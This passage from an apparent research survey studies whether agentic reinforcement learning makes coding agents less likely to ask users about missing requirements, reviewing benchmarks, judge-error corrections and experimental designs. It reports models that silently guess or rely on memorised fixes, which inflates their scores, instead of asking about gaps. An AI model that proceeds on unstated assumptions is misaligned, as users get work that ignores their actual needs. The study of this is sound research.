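*CodeMidas*, however, removes most of the situations in which a question would help. An AI agent builds each task by deleting working code from a project and describing what the code should do. A second check looks for tests that demand something the description doesn't mention. For example, if the description requires a certain type of error but not its wording, any wording passes. Ye and colleagues also rejected tasks where a reviewing agent judged a solution correct but the tests failed it. These precautions are sensible, because tests shouldn't punish a reasonable reading of the task. But real users often care about details they forgot to mention, and with these precautions, the choices that the description leaves open don't affect the reward. Asking about those choices during training would be pointless (δ would be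 0) even if a user were available.

Mehta and colleagues' tasks are similar in this respect. Experts wrote each repository specification to list the edge cases, exact interfaces and output formats that the tests would check, along with anything that had to stay the same. An agent trained on such tasks learns to read a specification closely and carry out all of it. Neither study tested whether it also learns to treat every specification as complete.

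### Swapping checkpoints in the middle of a task

A difference between two agents' final scores has two possible sources. One agent may reach better positions, or it may act better once it is there. *Reach or Solve?* separates the two by letting one checkpoint finish what another began. With the SkillRL checkpoints in the household simulator, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The SFT checkpoint begins a task. After each action, a program checks whether the task is now exactly two actions from completion.
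2. At the first such point, the run stops. The program has a record of every action so far.
3. The program resets the simulator and replays the recorded actions to recreate that point, once for each checkpoint.
4. The SFT checkpoint continues from one copy and the RL checkpoint from the other. Both see the same history and have two actions left.
5. The whole procedure is repeated with the RL checkpoint making the start.

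Runs that never come within two actions of completion count as failures in the totals. Excluding them would mean comparing the checkpoints on different sets of tasks, because a weak agent may get that close only on the easy ones.

| Checkpoint that starts | Runs that get within two actions | Finished from there by SFT | Finished from there by RL | Overall success, SFT finishing | Overall success, RL finishing |
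|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.3% | 43.8% | 93.8% | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| RL | 82.5% | 58.6% | 96.0% | 48.3% | 79.2% |

Each overall figure is the share of runs that got within two actions of finishing, multiplied by the share of those that finished. Reinforcement learning improved both shares, but the first improved more. The SFT checkpoint usually failed by repeating actions that changed nothing. Across all 115 recreated points, in rooms the models had not seen in training, the RL checkpoint finished 45 tasks that the SFT checkpoint didn't, and the SFT checkpoint finished none that the RL checkpoint didn't. In familiar rooms, the RL checkpoint finished 41 tasks that the SFT checkpoint didn't, and the SFT checkpoint finished 10 that the RL checkpoint didn't.

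On the trip-planning tasks, the second checkpoint took over just before the first checkpoint's final response and could make up to four more decisions. The 7-billion-parameter SFT model succeeded 20.0% of the time on its own. Success rose to 29.4% when the RL model took over from it, and was 38.9% when the SFT model took over from the RL model. So at that size, the information gathered earlier mattered more than the last few decisions, but at 1.5 billion parameters the order was reversed.

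### Using the swap to study questions

The same division works for asking. Let N be the share of runs that reach a point where the agent needs a fact only the user has, and let Q be the share of those runs in which it then asks. The share of all runs with a question at such a point is N × Q. In an invented example, a model reaches such a point in 60% of runs before training and asks in half of those, or 30% of all runs. After training, it explores more, reaches such a point in 90% of runs and asks in 30% of those, or 27% of all runs. The overall rate barely changes, even though the model asks far less often when it needs to.

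To measure Q fairly, a researcher would record one checkpoint's run up to the point where a needed fact is missing, restore that state for both checkpoints, and check whether each asks for the fact before making a change that depends on it. Repeating this with the other checkpoint's runs would show whether the result depends on which checkpoint produced the history.

HiL-Bench, a test built by Trinh and colleagues, illustrates why it matters to track the questions an agent asks partway through a task. In each of its 300 software and database tasks, human annotators put three to five gaps, such as a value that the code needs but nothing defines, which the agent can ask about with a dedicated tool. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description and the question tool. Most of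 the gaps weren't visible at the start, so a test that looks only at an agent's first response would miss most of the occasions for a question.

Some details of the original procedure would have to change. Two remaining actions are too few, because an agent may reasonably search a little further before it asks. The program that picks the swap point should use an event in the environment, such as the first time the agent opens the file with the undefined value, rather than a sign of doubt in the agent's reasoning. The swap should also come before the first checkpoint writes down an assumption. If the history already contains a decision to use a 30-second timeout, the second checkpoint has less reason to ask about the timeout, whatever its training.

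### Open-weight models in the clarification benchmarks

Three benchmarks test whether coding agents can get missing requirements from a simulated user, but only HiL-Bench includes a model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Models from open-weight families | Does the agent choose whether to ask? | Before-and-after pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambig-SWE* | Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-v2, Qwen3 Coder 480B | Not in the main test with a user | None |
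| *SWE-Clar* | GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3, Qwen-3.8 Max | No, the instructions require clarification | None |
| HiL-Bench | Qwen3-32B | Yes | Qwen3-32B, with a reward for asking |

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code. Another copy of GPT-4o played a user who knew the full description. Models that weren't told to interact went ahead on their own, so the researchers required interaction in the main test with a user. That test can therefore measure how well a model uses answers, but not how often it would choose to ask.

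Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-v2 date from 2024 and presumably had little or no reinforcement learning as coding agents, yet they didn't ask without prompting either. Models can therefore be reluctant to ask in this setting without agentic training. Because their ask rate is already so low, the setting is also a poor place to look for a fall in it.

Qwen3 Coder, the only one of the three built for this kind of work, asked the user which files to change in 18.6% of tasks, then often explored the repository and found the same files again. It solved 52.4% of the tasks in which it had received the file locations and 55.4% of the others. Chance could easily explain that gap, but the transcripts do suggest a fixed routine that new information barely altered. When no user was available, the model sometimes filled in missing details correctly from what it already knew, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues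 suspect inflated its score. This makes it harder to tell skilled inference from a habit of guessing, because a model that remembers a public repository's actual fix will appear to be an excellent guesser. The study included no earlier checkpoint of Qwen3 Coder, so none of these habits can be traced to its reinforcement learning.

*SWE-Clar*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests newer models on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork. The agent first questions a simulated client and then has to write the software without further help. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5% of the projects with no client, 39% after questioning one, and 71% when it had all the requirements from the start. Asking questions closed only about half of the gap between having no client and having all the requirements. When a judge model later checked the agents' understanding, the nine models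 tested still gave wrong answers on between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. The instructions told every agent to clarify the important details, so the results don't show how often these models would ask by default.

### The Qwen3-32B pair in HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues scored an agent's questions on recall, the share of gaps that the questions resolved, and precision, the share of questions that addressed a gap. An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of about 8%. The four models in the main comparison are all closed. For the training experiment, Trinh and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, rewarding it for each useful question and penalizing it by a smaller amount for each irrelevant or repeated one. They trained separate versions on software and on database queries, each with 120 tasks for training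 and 30 for testing.

The trained models improved in both precision and recall on the test tasks and completed more of them. A version trained only on database queries also asked better questions about software, and the other version improved on database queries. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to notice uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. The transfer partly supports this, but every task in the benchmark has at least three gaps, so a model that had only learned to expect gaps and ask specific questions about them would improve in much the same way. Testing the trained models on versions of the same tasks with no gaps would help distinguish between these explanations.

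This experiment does not show the effect of training that rewards only working code, but its materials could be used to study it. HiL-Bench has 200 public tasks, and an open-weight model plays the human who answers questions, so other researchers can reproduce the setting. They could run Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-Preview on these tasks with the same tools and prompt, and count the questions each model asks. If DeepSWE-Preview is confirmed to derive from Qwen3-32B, the comparison would directly test how reinforcement learning on coding tasks affects question-asking, provided that Qwen3-32B asks often enough for a decline to be visible.

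## Evaluation choices that distort the comparison, and a design that controls them

A test that suits one checkpoint better than the other can give a false result even when the pair is well matched, as Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-Preview may be. The prompt, response length limit, scoring method and choice of statistic can each create a false difference in clarification-seeking or hide a real one.

### Prompts

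A prompt distorts the comparison if it affects one checkpoint's ask rate more than the other's, or if it keeps both rates so low that neither can fall much further. A prompt that raises both rates by 10 percentage points leaves the difference between them unchanged.

The default ask rate can be very low. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) took 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. They asked ten models to answer the questions and, in a separate test, to judge whether each one was ambiguous. The table shows five of the models.

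| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4.1 did so on two of the 575, so a researcher who used this prompt on a similar model before and after reinforcement learning could not have detected a drop in clarification requests.

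Su and Cardie conclude that the models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. Their figures support this for GPT-4.1, which labeled ambiguous questions as ambiguous 24 points more often than clear ones. They hardly support it for Qwen2.5-14B, which labeled about two thirds of each kind as ambiguous. That model may fail to signal ambiguity because it can't tell which questions are ambiguous.

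Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most questions of the ten models, but it asked about clear questions as often as about ambiguous ones. In a test with only ambiguous questions, it would have looked like the best at detecting ambiguity. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, its ask rate fell to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and 0.5% on clear ones. A coding agent adds files to its context as it works, so two checkpoints that read different amounts may ask at different rates for this reason alone.

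Permission to ask questions can affect models very unequally. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, paired 654 images with instructions that had a hidden flaw, such as a request to put away "the computer" when several are on the desk. When the prompt let the models either ask a question or answer, GPT-4o asked a relevant question in about 51% of cases and o3, a reasoning model from the same company, in about 14%. When the prompt required a question, the figures were 96% and 95%. Reinforcement learning might change either a model's ability to ask a good question, which the second prompt tests, or how often it asks one when asking is optional. Because every instruction was flawed, the experiment didn't measure how often the models would raise a problem where there was none.

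Yan and colleagues also tried a system prompt that described a cautious assistant who questions the user's request when necessary. It raised the overall score by about 15 points for both GPT-4o and o3. But on ambiguous references, which a clarifying question would naturally resolve, GPT-4o's score fell by 6.5 points and o3's by 1.2. Encouraging a model to be careful is evidently much less effective than telling it that it may ask.

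The system prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues wrote for *AbstentionBench* directs the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient and to ask for clarification when a request is underspecified. With this prompt, abstention rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. But the judge did not distinguish between the two responses, so clarifying questions may account for little of the increase. The prompt also states that the model has no tools, so researchers would have to rewrite it for an agent.

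### Token limits and other settings

A limit on response length can affect only one of the two checkpoints. Kirichenko and colleagues found that 99.8% of the responses from non-reasoning models were shorter than 4,000 tokens, so a limit of that size hardly affected them. They stopped the reasoning models after 4,000 tokens of reasoning and made them write a final answer of up to 4,000 more. This cutoff would have stopped a model that was about to conclude that a problem had no solution.

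Their own tests suggest that the cutoff does not explain the reasoning models' low abstention. When they raised the reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention did not improve on the incomplete GSM8K problems and worsened on UMWP, the other set of word problems. R1-Distill-Llama-70B often finished reasoning on those two sets in fewer than 512 tokens, so a limit of 4,000 rarely interrupted it there. OpenAI's o1 has a setting for reasoning effort instead of a token limit, and its results were mixed. On incomplete science questions, it abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. These results don't rule out abstention recovering beyond 4,096 tokens, but there was no sign of that at lower limits.

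How Kirichenko and colleagues ended the reasoning may matter more than the limit. They inserted the words "Final Answer" after the trace to make the model stop thinking and reply, but gave the instruct parents no such cue. Text that announces an answer makes the model less likely to ask a question, much as the cutoff sentence in Qwen3's thinking budget does, so the cue could explain some of the difference in abstention. Running the instruct models with the same words would show how much.

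The two models in one pair also had different sampling settings. On the maths and science questions, s1.1 ran with no randomness, because this improved its accuracy, while its parent, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ran at a temperature of 0.8. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the s1.1 budget tests at 0.8 and found a similar trend, so temperature is unlikely to have caused the overall result. However, randomness considerably changed R1's ask rate in one of Huang and colleagues' samples.

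The safest limit for comparing agents is one that almost no run reaches. Researchers should report the share of each checkpoint's runs that do reach it. If 8% of the later model's runs end at the limit without a question, its true ask rate could be up to 8 points higher than measured, so a measured fall of 5 points could be due to the limit.

### Judges

Most of these studies use a judge model to classify responses. *AbstentionBench* used a small Llama model, which agreed with people on 88% of a sample. That figure gives limited support for comparing instruct and reasoning models, because the sample was about 150 responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to general questions. It included no responses from reasoning models and none to the maths and science sets. The judge also saw a label indicating whether the model should abstain. It was told that the label could be wrong, but a judge that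 relied on it would tend to count any response to an unanswerable question as an abstention, which would hide real differences between models.

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real questions (or abstentions) that it recognises. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves out. If a model's true ask rate is θ, the judge will report on average

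p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose a model asks for clarification on 30% of tasks both before and after training. Before training, its questions are short and the judge detects 95% of them. After training, it puts them at the end of long messages and the judge detects only 75%. If the judge's specificity is 95% in both cases, the measured ask rate will fall from 32% to 26% even though the true rate is unchanged.

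If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both checkpoints, it shrinks the measured difference but doesn't create a false one. The measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. In the human-labelled sample, the *AbstentionBench* judge had a sensitivity of 83%, and its other scores imply a specificity of about 91%. The multiplier is therefore about 0.74, so a true fall of 20 points would be measured as about 15.

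These figures give a rough idea of which published results judge error could explain. For it to explain the whole gap in abstention between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (71%) and s1.1 (43%), the judge would have had to miss about half of s1.1's abstentions but only 17% of Qwen's. That seems unlikely, though nobody has tested it. Judge error could much more easily explain the smaller Tülu 3 model's 2-point fall after RLVR, because a drop of about 3 points in the judge's sensitivity would produce it.

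A judge may make more errors on one checkpoint's outputs than on the other's. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a judge with people on more than 7,800 texts written by several language models, and the rate of disagreement varied with the model that wrote the text. The labels concerned hate speech, but the same problem could affect a comparison between checkpoints. Length is one plausible cause. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the bias from harmless padding was 0.547 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a small Qwen3 judge, compared with roughly 0.13 for stronger judges. Polling several copies of one judge only partly solves the problem, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

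*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats comparisons between models as more fragile than scores for a single model, because a correction that works for one model may fail for another.

Su and Cardie's judge, GPT-5 nano, labeled responses inconsistently. It marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to clear questions as answers, and none as refusals or as containing a clarifying question. By the definitions in its instructions, it should therefore have labeled 99.5% as answers and nothing else, but it gave that label to only 93.4%. The totals don't show which label was wrong. The 6-point discrepancy is larger than any ask rate in the experiment.

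Researchers can correct for known error rates by solving the equation above for θ, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

The judge's error rates come from a sample of responses that people have labelled, and a before-and-after comparison needs a separate sample for each checkpoint. People also make labelling errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how these carry over into the estimates of the judge's accuracy. At least two people should therefore label each response independently.

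The judge's verdict also depends on how much of the response it reads. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning trace, abstention recall rose and precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose traces are full of self-criticism. Yan and colleagues had models write their reasoning and answer in separate fields, and GPT-4o identified the hidden flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning but only 17.7% of its answers. If only one checkpoint writes a trace, scoring the trace gives that checkpoint an extra chance to express doubt. A user can't reply to a question that appears only in the trace, so the ask rate should count only questions in messages that reach the user.

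### More questions and better questions

A higher ask rate can go with a worse conversation. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built a benchmark called RegretBench, in which a simulated user has one of several possible meanings in mind. The model can ask up to five times before it answers. Its reward for a conversation is

R = U − C − P,

where U is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise, C is a cost proportional to the number of tokens it writes, and P is a penalty for unhelpful events such as irrelevant or redundant questions. Regret is the reward of a reference strategy minus the model's reward. The reference strategy works from the benchmark's own list of meanings and useful questions, so zero regret means doing as well as that strategy, which isn't necessarily the best possible one.

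| Model | Questioning turns | Right meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Think V2 | 4.08 | 74.5% | −4.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 79.5% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 79.3% | 0.66 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 1.39 | 79.9% | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 1.15 | 79.6% | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reasoning off | 0.96 | 63.9% | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reasoning on | 1.07 | 71.1% | 0.57 |

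K2-Think V2, an open reasoning model, asked questions more than three times as often as GPT-4.1 but found the right meaning slightly less often. If training had turned K2-Think V2 into GPT-4.1, questions would have fallen by 70% and users would have been better off. The two Grok rows show a milder case. With reasoning on, the model asked fewer questions and understood the user about equally well. Qwen, however, understood the user better in the setting where it asked more questions.

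The reward also biases the comparison by penalizing long output. K2-Think V2 asked about twice as many questions as Llama 4 Scout but received 21 times the penalty, so most of its penalty reflects the length of its output. A user who never sees the reasoning wouldn't mind its length in the same way. A comparison of checkpoints should therefore report the number of questions, the share that were useful, task success and the amount of text the user has to read separately before combining them into one score.

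The simulated user also affects the number of questioning turns. When Ta and colleagues made the user vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash with reasoning on went from 1.07 to 1.98 questioning turns, and its success fell by 4 points. A researcher who gave the two checkpoints different users, or one user who behaved inconsistently, could easily mistake this effect for a result of training.

### A test for one pair of checkpoints

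A fair test compares a checkpoint with its parent, when the only difference between them is agentic reinforcement learning. Each task should have a complete version and an underspecified version that omits one fact, which the task requires and only the user knows. People should confirm that the fact isn't in the files and that a competent worker couldn't infer it. Both checkpoints then attempt both versions in the same harness, once with a way to ask the user and once without.

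| Version of the task | With a way to ask | Without a way to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | How often the model asks unnecessarily | Whether it can do the task |
| Underspecified | How often it asks when it should | How well it guesses |

The right-hand column helps to distinguish the incentive hypothesis from the rival hypothesis of better inference, which predicts a larger improvement on the underspecified tasks than on the complete ones. The column also exposes faulty tasks, because if either checkpoint often supplies a fact that nobody could infer, it has probably found the fact in the files or remembers it from training.

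The simulated user should know only the missing fact and any details a real client would know, and should give the same reply to equivalent questions. If the agent has a messaging tool, the researchers should also search its ordinary text for questions, since a model may ask there instead of using the tool. For tasks with many steps, they can add the checkpoint-swapping procedure, which puts both models in the same half-finished task.

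Researchers should test each checkpoint with two prompts, the one its developer recommends and one common to both checkpoints. The recommended prompt and settings show how each model behaves when used as its developer intended, but differences between the recommendations may affect how often the models ask for clarification. A common prompt removes differences in wording, though it may suit one checkpoint better. If the later checkpoint asks less under both prompts, the wording is unlikely to be the cause. The common prompt should mention that the user is available without hinting that anything is missing, and a small trial should confirm that the earlier checkpoint asks often enough for a fall to be visible. Researchers should choose the common prompt before they see any results from the later checkpoint.

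For the human checks, evaluators should draw responses from every combination of checkpoint, task version and prompt. Labelers should see the responses in random order, each with its task and the messages to the user but without the checkpoint name or any reasoning trace. They should record whether the model asked a question before learning whether the task is the complete or the underspecified version. They can then judge whether the question sought the missing fact.

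### The estimate and the number of tasks

Write A₀ and A₁ for the ask rates before and after training, U for the underspecified tasks and C for the complete ones. The estimate is a difference of differences:

D = [A₁(U) − A₀(U)] − [A₁(C) − A₀(C)].

The first bracket is the change in how often the model asks when a task is missing information, and the second is the same change for complete tasks. Subtracting the second removes any general shift in how readily the model asks, which accounted for 7 of the 15 points in the earlier invented example. D alone can mislead if the asking rate on complete tasks was already close to zero and could not fall further, so the four rates should be reported with it.

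Many existing tests are too small for this purpose. Consider first the simpler problem of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% on underspecified tasks. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of independent tasks for each checkpoint is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. Estimating D takes more tasks than estimating a single difference because D combines four uncertain rates. If the rate of asking on complete tasks stays at 5%, detecting a D of −10 points takes about 365 tasks in each of the four groups.

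The calculation for 290 assumes that each checkpoint gets different tasks, 580 in all. In a paired design both checkpoints attempt the same ones, as in the power-seeking tests of Olmo 3 Think. Let b be the share of tasks on which only the earlier checkpoint asks, and c the share on which only the later one does. The fall in the ask rate is b − c, and the number of tasks becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

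| Only the earlier checkpoint asks (b) | Only the later checkpoint asks (c) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 14% | 290 |
| 15% | 5% | 150 |
| 10% | 0% | 70 |

All three rows describe the same fall from 30% to 20%. In the first, the checkpoints' decisions are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs, but both checkpoints can use the same 290 tasks. In the others, the two checkpoints tend to ask about the same tasks, as a model and the one trained from it probably would, so the test needs far fewer tasks. Researchers don't know b and c in advance, so a cautious one would plan for 290 tasks or estimate b and c from a trial. The last figure is approximate because the formula works poorly when one of the shares is zero.

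Running each task several times gives a better estimate of how often the model asks about that task, but it can't replace a variety of tasks. Suppose a researcher runs 58 tasks five times each, for 290 runs, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. The effective number of independent runs is 290 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 97. Researchers should therefore average the runs within each task and treat the task as the unit of analysis.

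### Rerunning the reinforcement learning stage

Even a flawless test of a published pair can't separate the effects of a stage's tasks, rewards and harness. Separating them would require rerunning the stage with one thing changed at a time, as with Tülu 3.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this for a different stage of training, to find out how much a single exposure to a document changes a language model. They used OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3. Ai2 had released the starting checkpoint for a late stage of its pretraining, along with the 50 billion tokens of data and the random seed that fixed their order. Banaei and colleagues repeated that stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text pieces with their own documents. Ai2's official run served as the control.

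They chose 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and used a coin flip to decide which document in each pair went into the training data. For each document, they measured the gain, which is the difference between the two models in average log-probability per token. They then subtracted the excluded document's gain from the included document's gain and averaged the results over all pairs. This is a difference of differences like D, and the excluded documents correspond to the complete tasks.

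The second subtraction was essential. Banaei and colleagues calculate that without the matched partners, their main estimate would have been about twice as large. On scientific papers, documents that neither model had seen gained 0.042, more than the 0.023 that the paired comparison attributed to being in the training data. The new model had seen many similar papers, which raised the probability of the unseen ones too.

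Their results also show the value of a good control. An 80% chance of detecting the effect in a one-sided test took 13 pairs of documents with Ai2's run as the control, 14 with an official run that used another seed, and 87 with the checkpoint from before the stage. The last comparison resembles the usual before-and-after test of reinforcement learning, in which everything else the stage changed adds noise.

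Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the same SFT, DPO and RLVR, and about 89% of the average effect remained. They changed the data used before post-training but not the reinforcement learning, and they measured the probability of text, so the study provides no evidence about clarifying questions. But it shows that outsiders can rerun an official stage closely enough to isolate a small change.

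An experiment on clarifying questions could start from one SFT or DPO checkpoint and train three versions of an agent, rewarding each only for completing the task.

| Version | Training tasks | User during training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All complete | Absent |
| 2 | Some underspecified | Absent |
| 3 | Some underspecified | Answers questions |

Versions 2 and 3 differ only in whether a question can get an answer. If the incentive hypothesis is right, version 2 will ask fewer questions than version 3 on new underspecified tasks. Comparing versions 1 and 2 would show whether practice with incomplete tasks matters when nobody can answer questions. A fourth version, trained for about as long to imitate successful runs from version 1, would help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the tasks. Olmo 3's published recipe covers single-turn problems, so researchers would need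 to combine its checkpoints with an open set of agent tasks.

In the OLMo 2 study, a fixed seed guaranteed that two pretraining runs saw the same text. A fixed seed can't do this in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts, so two versions see different material after the first update even with identical tasks and seeds. Chance differences between runs could therefore be much larger, and each version needs several runs. If the rate of asking for clarification varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, three runs of each version give the difference between versions a standard error of about 4 points, however many tasks the researchers test them on.
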